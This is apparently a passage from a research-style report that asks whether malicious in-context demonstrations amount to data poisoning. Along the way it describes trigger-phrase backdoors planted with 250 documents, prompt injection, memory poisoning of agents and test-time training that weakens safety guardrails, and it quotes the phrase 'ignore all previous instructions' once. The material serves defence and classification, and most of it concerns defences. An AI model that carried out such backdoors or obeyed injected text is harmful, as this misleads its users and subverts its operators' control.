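This is the functional argument applied to a system built to learn from its context. It is more convincing there than for a small language model, which may only use its demonstrations to recognise a task it already knows. The group acknowledges that the corruption happens "only at test time" and does not affect the training of the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The group still calls this "poisoning" because the agent is learning during the attack.

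## The case for calling them attacks on a finished model

The main argument against classifying malicious demonstrations as poisoning is that they reach the model after training has ended and leave it unchanged. Official definitions in the United States and the European Union support this argument.

Suppose an attacker has swapped the labels in the booking site's prompt. If the site compares its copy of the model with the original file, every weight will match. Once the site corrects the three demonstrations, the next review gets the right label without any retraining. The attack doesn't affect other companies that use the same model, because their prompts don't contain the bad text.

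The site sends the same three demonstrations with every review. The model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so it processes the malicious text 10,000 times. This is how the attack can still spoil 10,000 labels, which is the main reason for saying that demonstrations select a classifier. In Barreno and colleagues' notation, $f$ is the model with its fixed weights, and the evaluation set $E$ holds 10,000 prompts that happen to begin the same way.

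### What poisoned weights do

Poisoned training data affects a model very differently. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how little of it an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

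The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250, whatever the size of the model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The group found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

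An attacker can write these documents before the model exists. Afterwards, anyone who puts the trigger in a prompt gets gibberish, and the documents that caused it don't appear in that prompt. ICLAttack also creates a backdoor, but it works only in prompts that contain the attacker's demonstrations, where someone reading the logs could find them.

Later training can weaken a backdoor in a model's weights. In another test, Souly and colleagues gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. Still, removing a backdoor takes more training, whereas a demonstration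 stops working once someone deletes it from the prompt.

### One input through one channel

The case also draws on the fact that a language model receives its demonstrations and its query together, as one sequence of tokens.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an application will paste into its prompt. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV telling a recruitment tool to approve them. SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, but developers can prevent it because database software can keep commands separate from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains that a language model has no such separation, since for the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

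David C's point about instructions and data applies equally to demonstrations and queries. Some of the attacks in *ICL-Evader* exploit this with a query that imitates the prompt's format. If demonstrations are training data, such an attacker has altered the training set by submitting a test item. Treating the whole prompt as test data avoids this odd result.

This argument is weaker than the one about weights. The booking site's operators know which demonstrations they wrote, even if the model can't identify them, and they can guard the demonstration file separately from the reviews. Barreno and colleagues' games depend on what the attacker controls, which can be clear even when the model can't treat the attacker's text differently.

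### Where the NIST taxonomy draws the line

*Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Published in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2 E2025, it is meant to give the field a standard vocabulary, though its use is voluntary.

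The taxonomy separates training-stage attacks from deployment-stage attacks. Its glossary defines poisoning as interference with a model "during its training stage", which for generative models means pre-training and fine-tuning. Attacks through the prompt are inference-time attacks, which belong to the deployment stage.

Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by what the attacker can control. With training data control, the attacker can insert or change training samples. Query access means being able to send inputs to the model, and resource control means being able to change documents, web pages or other material that the model will read while in use. (A fourth capability, model control, covers changes to the weights themselves.)

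The taxonomy's index of attacks has no entry for planted demonstrations, but the capabilities show where they would go:

| How the demonstration reaches the model | Capability | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is the system's user and types it into the prompt | Query access | Direct prompting attack |
| The attacker changes a web page or a pool of examples from which an application fills its prompts | Resource control | Indirect prompt injection |
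| The attacker slips it into data that a developer then uses for fine-tuning | Training data control | Data poisoning |

The same mislabelled restaurant review could appear in any of the three rows. ICLPoison belongs in the second, because its attacker corrupts a pool of examples that someone else uses in prompts. ICLAttack is harder to place because its attacker has access to the whole deployment and can rewrite the prompt template. That looks more like an ordinary break-in, and the taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to traditional cybersecurity.

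NIST isn't entirely strict about the word "poisoning". Under indirect prompt injection, it lists "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker plants documents in a retrieval system's database. One such attack needs only a single document. NIST uses the popular name here but still classifies the technique by the attacker's capability and the timing of the attack.

A bigger problem is that the taxonomy defines the training stage as the one in which a model "learns parameters that minimize its error against an objective function". Taken literally, this implies that nobody can poison a nearest-neighbours classifier, but Jia and colleagues describe such an attack. The definition works well for neural networks but seems too narrow for learners that store their examples and use them later. A prompted model most resembles these learners, so the taxonomy can't settle the question by definition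 alone.

### What the EU's AI Act counts as training data

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions of training data and input data in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Point 29 defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". Point 33 defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires directly, "on the basis of which the system produces an output".

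A demonstration in a prompt is input data. The booking site gives it to the model, which bases its answer partly on it. It isn't training data, because the model's learnable parameters don't change. If the site later fine-tunes a model on the same three reviews, they become training data for that model.

Both definitions are still in force. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed one other definition in Article 3 and added two about company size, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026).

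One European Commission document could be read as supporting the view that prompt examples count as training data. Providers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) exempts data that a model uses in operation, such as retrieved documents, "unless the model actively learns from this input data". This exception more plausibly refers to models that keep updating their weights on data from users than to in-context learning. Retrieved documents also reach the model through its prompt, so counting in-context learning as active learning would threaten the exemption for them.

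The European Commission acknowledges in a footnote that operational data may significantly influence outputs. The legal classification of data therefore depends on how a system uses it, and a malicious demonstration can do serious harm while remaining input data. Legislators didn't write these definitions to classify attacks, which makes them better evidence of how people ordinarily use the terms than of how in-context learning works.

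### Frozen models that still undergo training

Researchers don't always separate training from use. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack during the training phase and contrasts it with attacks on inputs at inference. Yet its chapter on language models includes ICLPoison and ICLAttack. The chapter notes that in-context learning "operates at the inference stage and does not modify model weights", and that traditional defences may therefore struggle.

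The same chapter also covers prompt injection, including the familiar command to ignore all previous instructions. "Data poisoning" then covers almost any malicious text a model might read, which is a good practical reason to prefer the narrower definition. But the inconsistency could also mean that the survey's definition was too narrow.

The survey also describes prefix tuning, which shows why unchanged weights alone are a poor test of whether an attack is poisoning. Prefix tuning freezes a model and trains a short series of vectors that go in front of each input. In experiments on two small models, corrupting 1% to 10% of the training examples was enough to plant lasting malicious behaviour in these vectors. The model's original weights stayed the same, as they would after a malicious demonstration, but this was clearly poisoning because training had fitted new parameters to bad data.

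The AI Act's test correctly counts the examples used to fit the vectors as training data, because the vectors are learnable parameters. Demonstrations in an ordinary prompt still don't qualify, since the model reads them as they are. The case for calling attacks on these demonstrations inference-time attacks should therefore rest on the fact that no stored parameters are fitted, which is slightly different from saying that the model is frozen.

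### When the malicious text stays

Even if the effect ends when the text leaves the prompt, the text may stay there or come back. A company may use the same saved prompt for months, and a retrieval system can bring back the same bad document whenever a user asks about its subject. Many AI agents, programs that let a model carry out tasks over many steps, also keep a memory of earlier sessions.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier attack, AgentPoison, that inserted malicious demonstrations into an agent's long-term memory or retrieval database. A trigger then made the agent retrieve them.

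*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, describes an agent's memory with two formulas:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

$M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the record of what happened in that session. $U$ stands for whatever the system does to store new memories. Before each session, the retrieval step $\rho$ uses the user's request $x_t$ to pick out the memories $c_t$ that the agent will read. Suppose an attacker can tamper with one thing the agent sees in its first session, such as the result of a web search:

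1. The false result becomes part of the session's record, $\tau_1$.
2. When the session ends, $U$ may write it into the memory, $M_1$.
3. In the fifth session, the user makes a related request, and $\rho$ retrieves the false result from $M_4$.
4. The agent acts on it. Its mistake becomes part of $\tau_5$ and can enter the memory too, so the damage may build up.

The attacker does nothing after the first session. $U$ plays the part here that retraining plays for the spam filter.

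Persistence also makes these attacks harder to stop. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover attacks on memory, and that agents which write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. *MemPoison* (2026) contrasts ordinary jailbreaks, which affect only the current response, with planted memories that stay inactive until a later query contains the trigger.

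Defenders of the finished-model view can reply that although the database persists, the model is unchanged. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) divides attacks on memory into two stages. First, the attacker plants a record whose key resembles the queries they expect, so that the agent is likely to retrieve it. Then the retrieved record misleads the model through in-context learning, as any other malicious demonstration would. Only the record lasts between sessions, and the attack ends when someone deletes it.

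This is a fair description of most attacks on memory, but those attacks could still be poisoning. A nearest-neighbours classifier also keeps its examples in storage, and deleting a bad one completely undoes the damage. If corrupting those examples counts as poisoning, then an attack can be poisoning even if it is easy to reverse.

In some systems, deleting the attacker's text doesn't undo the attack. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* attacks a defence that writes its own security rules after observing harmful behaviour. The defence observes a genuinely harmful episode and writes a rule that blocks similar attacks but also causes a lasting availability failure. The attacker never touches the stored rules. Because the defence wrote the bad rule itself, the rule would stay in force after someone had deleted all the attacker's text. By NIST's definition this isn't poisoning,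 because no model has gone through a training stage. But the system has learned a false general rule from bad examples and applies it to new cases, as a poisoned spam filter does.

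## Whether the gradient-descent result settles the classification

The gradient-descent account seems to offer a way around this dispute over definitions. If a model really trains on its demonstrations, then they are training data, and an attacker who corrupts them is poisoning the model. Step by step, the argument goes:

1. When a language model reads demonstrations, it runs gradient descent on them.
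2. Whatever gradient descent fits is training data.
3. An attacker who controls training data is carrying out a causative attack.
4. So an attacker who plants malicious demonstrations is carrying out a causative attack.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't settle the classification. Nobody has shown that the first premise holds for the models people use, and the second is false for the only kind of weight update that researchers have proved for those models. The conclusion is still right in many cases, for reasons that have little to do with gradient descent.

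### Whether models run gradient descent on demonstrations

There is good evidence for the first step in small transformers trained on regression problems, but little in pretrained language models. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a paper on whether large general models can replace specialised ones, lists implicit Bayesian inference among the rival explanations. It also cites Hill and colleagues' finding that regression-trained transformers fail on unfamiliar kinds of prompt as a counterexample to the informal claim that a network with good in-context results must have learned a general procedure.

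Suppose some models run gradient descent on their demonstrations and others don't. The booking site, whose prompt still has the swapped labels, switches from a model that does to one that doesn't and gets the same wrong answers. If the type of attack depended on the model's algorithm, the attack would no longer be poisoning after the switch, even though the attacker had done nothing new.

That would be strange in a taxonomy of attacks, because the axis that separates causative from exploratory attacks "describes the capability of the attacker", according to Barreno and colleagues. A discovery about a model's internals is relevant only if it shows that the attacker can reach data the model learns from.

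### If every token updates the weights

The theorem in *Learning without training* does apply to pretrained models, at least in its extended forms. It gives every prompt an implicit weight update, and the revised version also lets us choose which part of the prompt to replace with a weight change. In the restaurant prompt, that part could be a demonstration, the instruction on the first line, or the first half of the review the model has to judge.

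If an implicit update is enough to make text training data, then all of these are training data, and so are the strings of odd characters that attackers add to a request to get past a model's safeguards. NIST (2025) describes "universal" strings, which work whatever the rest of the request contains, and classes them as attacks on a deployed model.

The same algebra even works on a spam filter that has no prompt. Suppose the filter counts the words "watch" and "meeting", gives them the weights $w = (2, -1)$ and blocks any message with a positive score. An advertisement with one "watch", $x = (1, 0)$, scores 2. The spammer pads it with three uses of "meeting", which adds $\delta = (0, 3)$, and the score falls to $-1$. We can get the same score for the original advertisement by changing the weights:

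$$\Delta w = \frac{(w\delta)\,x^T}{\lVert x\rVert^2} = \frac{-3 \cdot (1, 0)}{1} = (-3, 0)$$

The new weights are $(-1, -1)$, and the unpadded advertisement scores $-1$. But padding a message with innocent words is a standard exploratory attack. If implicit updates made it causative, almost no attack would count as exploratory. The equivalence also hides the main difference between the two kinds of attack, which is whether the filter itself changes. Padding leaves the filter unchanged, so the next advertisement with a single "watch" still scores 2.

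### The narrower result about labelled pairs

The narrower result avoids this problem because the model reduces a real loss, the squared error on the demonstrations. Von Oswald and colleagues proved it for linear attention, and *Learning without training* recovers it as a special case of the general theorem.

Each term of this loss compares a prediction with a known answer. The query has no answer yet, so it adds no term, and neither would an instruction or a string of odd characters. The demonstrations therefore count as training data and the rest of the prompt doesn't. The fitted weight is also the same for every query, as it would be after real training. An attack that changes only the query counts as exploratory, as it should.

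The argument therefore works for a network of this kind. But *Learning without training* calls an exact equivalence for general non-linear networks "analytically intractable" and leaves it open. It does report that implicit updates and real fine-tuning point in similar directions in a small softmax transformer, though that transformer had been trained on regression problems.

Neither of the two results in the gradient-descent literature settles whether prompt examples count as training data. The general theorem covers pretrained language models, but under it everything in the prompt is training data, not just the demonstrations. Nobody has proved the narrower result, under which only the demonstrations are training data, for pretrained language models.

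### When the gradient steps are real

Some systems do change their weights while in use. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the system takes a few gradient steps on the query itself or on a small set of related examples, answers with the changed weights, and then discards them. If an attacker supplied the related examples, it would be hard to deny that the attacker had corrupted training data, even though the damage lasts for only one answer.

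When the system trains on the query alone, the two categories overlap because the same text is both the training set and the item to be judged. An attacker who alters that text changes only one answer, as in an evasion attack, even though the system was trained on the text by real gradient descent.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat service that keeps its updates for longer. After each user message except the last, the service takes a gradient step on that message to update an adapter, a small set of extra weights. It keeps the adapter until the session ends. Each of these messages is therefore a request when it arrives and then training data for the model that answers later messages.

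The group ran each session twice with the same user messages, once with the updates and once without, and the model could read the earlier messages both times. The updates raised the share of sessions in which the model complied with a harmful final request by an average of 13 percentage points across four models. When the service answered the same messages but trained on unrelated or harmless text, most of the increase disappeared.

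This experiment separates a message's effect as training data from its effect as context. Nobody could run it on an implicit update, because the only way to switch off that update is to remove the text. This seems a good reason not to treat an implicit update as training in its own right.

### Whether control of training data is enough

The third step also depends on how one defines a causative attack. Demontis and colleagues call an attack causative when the attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and exploratory when the attacker can manipulate only test data. Read literally, neither category covers someone who corrupts the booking site's demonstrations but never writes a review. Barreno and colleagues' definition fits that case better because it requires only control over training data.

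If demonstrations are training data, a user who types false demonstrations followed by their own query is a causative attacker under both definitions. This is awkward because Barreno and colleagues' games need a defender who chooses the learning procedure and bears the losses from its mistakes on the evaluation data. Here, nobody else uses the classifier that the demonstrations produce, so its mistakes harm only that user.

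Control also comes in degrees. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested an attacker who could choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into a tabular model's context, but couldn't alter any. The attacker favoured rows that lay close to the opposite class. Even when these made up 20% of the context, accuracy showed no systematic decline. By Barreno and colleagues' definition, an attacker with this much influence over the training data would still be causative, but the attack achieved nothing. (The group warns that other ways of choosing rows might work better.)

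### Poisoning without gradient descent

A learner can be open to poisoning without running gradient descent. SpamBayes, the filter that Barreno and colleagues poisoned with dictionary words, learns by counting. It scores each word by estimating how likely a message containing it is to be spam. In a simplified version, a word that has appeared in one spam message and 19 legitimate ones has a score of 5%. After an attacker plants ten more spam messages containing that word, the score rises to 11 out of 30, or about 37%. Barreno and colleagues show that these scores can be written as the solution to a loss-minimisation problem, but the filter computes them without gradient steps. A nearest-neighbours classifier does even less in training, since it only stores its examples.

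The same is true of a model that uses its demonstrations to work out which known task it faces. In the earlier example of Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, three good demonstrations, each multiplying the odds by four, raised the right task's probability from 10% to 88%. If an attacker replaces one of them with a demonstration that favours the wrong task by the same factor, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{9} \cdot 4 \cdot 4 \cdot \frac{1}{4} = \frac{4}{9}$$

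and the right task's probability is only 31%. One false example has changed the task that the model applies to every later query, even though the model has fitted nothing.

The case for classifying malicious demonstrations as poisoning depends on how they affect other queries, so it would still hold if researchers proved that pretrained models only recognise tasks.

### Four points of disagreement

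The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that malicious demonstrations change a model's answers without changing its stored weights. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) uses the compromise term "test-time poisoning" for attacks through prompts and demonstrations that leave the weights unchanged. The sides disagree about which features of an attack should decide its name, and four of these features matter most.

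A poisoned context can affect many queries, just as poisoned training data can. Nassiri and colleagues showed this with models that sort network traffic into benign and malicious. They planted 10 rows among 2,000, each with the same artificial pattern and the label "benign". On one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of the malicious traffic that carried the pattern as benign, and TabICL did so for 99.7%.

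The number of queries affected can't be the whole test, though, because NIST's universal strings also work on many requests. The attacker has to insert such a string into each request, just as Nassiri and colleagues had to put their pattern into each malicious query. A better test is whether a planted item changes the answers to queries the attacker never touched. In another of the group's tests, flipping labels at a 20% rate, the highest tried, cut TabICL's accuracy on unaltered traffic to 88.2%, while TabPFN-2.5 still scored 98.9%. Changing the answer to even one untouched query is enough, since the spam-filter attack on a single message also counted as poisoning.

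People who see demonstrations as ordinary input stress that the effect ends with the prompt, but the term "poisoning" is also used for attacks with temporary effects. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, has an entry called *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. It covers attacks that "persistently change the behavior" of an agent, yet it includes text that stays in only one conversation thread. Feng and colleagues also use the term "poisoning", although their service discards the adapter after each session.

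The end of a session is a rather arbitrary cut-off. It matters more whether the planted item keeps working after the attacker has stopped. Dash and colleagues use this criterion to distinguish a prompt injection, which has to be in an agent's context every time, from an attack on the agent's memory, which needs only one successful write.

NIST notes that a system's main user is the attacker in a direct prompting attack but often the victim of an indirect prompt injection. Poisoning in the older sense resembles indirect injection, because the spammer corrupts somebody else's filter.

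In the exploratory game, the defender has to move before seeing any contaminated data. Training data arrive earlier, so the defender can inspect them and remove bad examples before they affect a decision. Whether the defender can do the same with a prompt depends on how the system builds it. A prompt saved in a file can be inspected weeks before it is used, but NIST points out that many applications assemble their context "in a query-dependent way" while they run.

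Reach and inspection deserve the most weight because they match the structure of Barreno and colleagues' games. In those games, the classifier $f$ exists before the evaluation data and then classifies all of them. Data that were in place before the query and that affect queries the attacker didn't write function as a training set. Duration is mostly a matter of degree. We can tell from the victim's identity whether the attacker has corrupted anyone else's classifier.

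### Four cases

Applied to four common situations, these tests give different verdicts:

| Where the malicious text is | Affects queries the attacker didn't write? | Keeps working after the attacker stops? | Harms someone else? | Open to inspection before the query? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt in a product | Yes, potentially all of them | Yes, until someone edits the prompt | Yes | Yes | Poisoning |
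| Retrieval store | Yes, those that retrieve it | Yes, until someone deletes it | Yes | The store is, the finished prompt isn't | Poisoning, if the planted items serve as examples |
| Prompt written entirely by one user | No | No | At most the provider | No | Exploratory attack |
| An agent's saved memory | Yes, later requests that retrieve it | Yes | Usually | Yes, between sessions | Poisoning of the agent |

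The booking site's prompt is the clearest case. The attacker who swapped its labels can make the site misclassify reviews the attacker has never seen, and the site could have caught the problem by testing the prompt on reviews with known labels. The attacker has poisoned the site's classifier, which consists of the model and the demonstrations together. The finished-model side is right that the model itself is undamaged, but the site's customers use the whole classifier.

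An experiment could overturn this verdict. A researcher would swap the labels, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and compare the classifier's answers before and after the swap on reviews the attacker never saw. If the answers barely change, as one would expect from a small model that mostly ignores labels, the classifier doesn't learn from the data the attacker changed, and the attack is a failed attempt at poisoning.

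A retrieval store is harder to classify because its contents vary. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers planted documents that are retrieved for one question, and its *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content that common queries would often retrieve. In both cases other people write the queries, so even the narrower attack can affect a query that the attacker never altered. If the store holds labelled examples that the system picks for each prompt, it resembles a nearest-neighbours classifier's training set, and "poisoning" is the right word.

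But MITRE's definition of RAG poisoning also includes false information and hidden instructions. A planted web page can tell a model to ignore its user without giving it any examples to learn from. One way to test whether the model is learning from planted text is to move the text from the examples into the query. If the attack works just as well there, the text's role as an example contributes nothing, and "prompt injection" describes the attack better. If the attack works only when the text is among the examples, the model is probably learning from it.

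Saved memory can contain something very close to a demonstration. In one attack that Dash and colleagues describe, an outsider writes a fake record of a past success, listing the task, approach and outcome in the same format as the agent's own records. The agent stores the record and follows the same procedure in later sessions. Across the six kinds of attack in their benchmark, the average success rate on two agents was about 50%.

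Other planted memories are closer to false facts. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to make assistants store invented information about their users, which could lie dormant and affect several later conversations. GPT-5.5 stored the planted memories in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, describes a similar weakness in the coding agent Claude Code as "persistent prompt injection" in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). That name fits a fake record of past work less well than it fits planted commands, since the agent generalises from the record to new tasks.

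The timing is another reason to call this "poisoning". In *MemoryDojo*'s model of memory, someone could inspect new entries between sessions, although Dash and colleagues found that agents typically store them without any check. The classification would change if planted memories worked only when the attacker also supplied something in the later session, because the attacker would then have to be present each time, as with ordinary prompt injection.

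False demonstrations from a user who writes the whole prompt are classified differently, because they arrive with the query, affect only that user's answers and stop working when the user stops sending them. A user trying to get past the provider's safeguards may harm the provider, but other users get the same answers as before. Even proof that the model takes exact gradient steps on these demonstrations wouldn't change the classification, because the resulting classifier would be used only for that user's queries.

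Real weight updates could change whether prompt examples count as training data. In the service that Feng and colleagues studied, a user's earlier messages train the weights used to answer later ones. Those messages are therefore training data in the ordinary sense, although their effect stays within that user's session. If a provider carried such updates over to other customers, a malicious user would be in the same position as a spammer whose mail ends up in the filter's next training set.

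## What the classification changes for defenders

Defenders who treat malicious demonstrations as poisoning will check where they came from and limit each one's influence, while those who treat them as evasion will try to make the finished model harder to fool. For a fixed prompt like the booking site's, the poisoning defences mostly fit better, though they are weaker than on large training sets because a prompt contains so few examples.

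### What worked for the spam filter

Barreno and colleagues describe two strategies against causative attacks: remove bad data from the training set, or use a learning procedure that bad data can't move far. For the first, they designed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message before the filter trains on it:

1. Train a small filter on 100 existing messages and measure its accuracy on 100 others with known labels.
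2. Add the new message to the training set, train again and measure the accuracy again.
3. Do the same with two more pairs of training and test sets, and average the changes.
4. Reject the message if it lowers accuracy much more than ordinary messages do. The cut-off is three standard deviations below the median change for 50 ordinary messages.

RONI rejected every message in the dictionary attacks, which brought the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes passed back up to 95%. When there was no attack, RONI rejected about 3% of messages. The share of legitimate mail that got through fell from 97% to 95%, but the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%.

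RONI did much worse against the attack on a single message. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages, and the filter classified the target as legitimate just 21% of the time. This is probably because the test messages had little in common with the target, so they didn't reveal the damage. The group's unoptimised version of RONI also made training about 100 times slower, and RONI may reject genuine examples of a new kind of spam.

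The second strategy draws on robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points can't move far. One measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the share of the data an attacker must corrupt to move an estimate as far as they like. A single bad value is enough for a mean, but a median holds until about half the values are bad. The hijacked prompt had the demonstrations $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(3, -13.33)$, which made a gradient step answer $-4$ to the query 2. The ratios of answer to input are 2, 2 and $-4.44$, so a learner that used their median would get a weight of 2 and the right answer, 4.

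Barreno and colleagues recommend robust procedures but don't report testing any on SpamBayes. Users of a language model can't choose how it combines its demonstrations anyway, so any robustness of this kind has to come from outside the model.

They suggest countering exploratory attacks by limiting what an attacker can learn from the filter. A bounced email or a remotely loaded image can show a spammer whether a message got through, so a defender can block both. The defender can also send back false signals or make some decisions at random. These measures make an attack harder but don't stop it, and the group gives no SpamBayes results for them. The measures wouldn't help against the attacks in *ICL-Evader*, which need no test inputs.

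### Checking the demonstrations

The booking site has three demonstrations, so someone can read them all. It can also keep a history of changes to the prompt, restrict who may edit it and have a second person approve each edit. Reading the demonstrations would catch swapped labels but might miss ICLAttack, whose demonstrations have correct labels. A record of who added them could still reveal the tampering.

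Checking sources is harder when the examples come from somebody else. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) considers pools of examples that attackers have corrupted without the users' knowledge. One possible defence is a search tool that picks the most relevant examples, but it still let 42% of the poisoned examples into the prompt.

Automatic filters mostly look for odd text. In He et al.'s tests of ICLPoison, a filter based on perplexity (how improbable a text is under a language model) could most easily spot examples with added tokens. Examples with swapped synonyms had perplexity close to that of clean examples.

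Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) adapts well to prompt examples, and it takes less computation because it needs no training runs. The site can remove one demonstration at a time and measure how well the model labels 100 reviews with known answers. For three demonstrations, this takes 400 calls to the model, including 100 with the full prompt, and the site only needs to run the test when someone changes the prompt. RONI is still weak against attacks on a single target.

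With thousands of demonstrations, removing them one by one takes too long. Influence functions are a faster, standard way to estimate how much one training example matters without retraining. They normally depend on how training changed the weights, but a prompt doesn't change the weights. *DETAIL* (2024) therefore adopts the gradient-descent account. It assumes that the model fits a ridge regression to its own internal representations of the demonstrations, then calculates each demonstration's influence on that regression.

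The researchers gave Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B prompts with 20 demonstrations, four of them mislabelled. They replaced the labels with arbitrary letters so the models had to learn from the examples. DETAIL found the mislabelled ones much more efficiently than the method of removing demonstrations one at a time, which did little better than chance and took about ten times as long.

This looks like a practical success for the gradient-descent account, but newer results make it doubtful. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, also fit a ridge regression to a model's internal representations, in their case those of tabular models. They treat it only as a convenient stand-in for the model. Each demonstration's score is

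$$T_i = h_i\,\lVert r_i\rVert^2$$

where $r_i$ is the gap between the regression's prediction and the demonstration's label, and $h_i$ is larger for demonstrations with unusual representations. A high score suggests that the rest of the context doesn't support the label.

They mislabelled 20% of the rows in 38 datasets and measured how often each method ranked a mislabelled row above a correct one. Guessing would score 0.5.

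| Method | TabDPT | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one row at a time | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| TICDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DETAIL | 0.47 | 0.37 |

TICDA took less than three seconds on average, hundreds of times faster than removing rows one at a time. So a regression can be useful for finding bad demonstrations whether or not the model runs one itself. However, the errors in both studies were random. An attacker could plant several false demonstrations that support one another, making each look less suspicious.

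### Voting over groups of demonstrations

Voting limits the damage from bad examples without identifying them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a training set into non-overlapping subsets, trains a classifier on each and takes the majority vote. A poisoned example can affect only the classifier whose subset contains it. The method could guarantee at least half of its predictions against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, and against nine on the harder CIFAR-10.

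To do this with a prompt, the defender divides the demonstrations into groups and gives the model each group separately, with the same query. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, state the rule for training data, which matches the one that Jia and colleagues proved for nearest neighbours. If the leading answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, the result can't change after $k$ changes to the data as long as

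$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2k + 1$$

Suppose nine groups of demonstrations vote 8 to 1 for "Negative". The lead is 7, so $k$, the number of bad demonstrations the result can withstand, is at most 3. Three bad demonstrations in different groups can each flip one vote, narrowing the result to 5 to 4, and a fourth in another group can reverse it.

The bound allows for the worst possible result from every group that contains a bad demonstration, so it holds whether the model runs gradient descent, recognises a known task or does something else. But it requires that changing one demonstration never moves the others into different groups.

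The booking site could make three groups of one demonstration each. A unanimous vote would then tolerate one bad demonstration, but not the attack in which all three labels were swapped. One demonstration may also not be enough for the model to work out the task.

Voting doesn't protect anything the groups share. The template version of ICLAttack would alter every group's prompt, and a malicious query reaches every group too. Similarly, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

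Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, tested voting on retrieved passages. Their system, RobustRAG, retrieves ten passages and by default asks the model to answer from each one separately. The attacker adds passages, which push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. The answer is safe if its lead in votes from the remaining honest passages is larger than the number of added passages.

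Llama-2-7B answered 79% of multiple-choice questions correctly with ordinary retrieval and 78% with voting. Voting guaranteed a correct answer to 69% of the questions whatever an attacker put into one passage, but it guarantees nothing if half the passages are bad.

Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and asks the model to write a reply from the common ones. On short-answer questions, it could guarantee only 26% to 38% of answers. It did better against actual attacks. In one dataset, a prompt injection succeeded against Llama-2-7B on 97% of questions without the defence and 12% with it. RobustRAG took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval, because ten short prompts take less time to process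 than ten long ones.

*PRA-RAG* (2026), a more recent defence, combines answers from several sets of three passages drawn from the eight most relevant. These sets can overlap, so one bad passage may affect more than one set, and the simple vote count no longer applies.

### Privacy and poisoning

The closest tests of voting across groups of demonstrations come from privacy research. Demonstrations may contain medical notes or customer complaints, which a model's answers can reveal. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023) divides the demonstrations into separate groups, pairs each group with the query and combines the answers under differential privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that changing any one example has only a limited effect on the probability of each output.

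In the voting procedure that *SnapAudit* (2025) describes, the system adds random noise to each label's count after the groups vote, then returns the label with the highest total. The amount of noise depends on how far one demonstration can move the counts. One demonstration can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, a distance of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$. The same change reduces the leader's margin by 2 in the poisoning bound.

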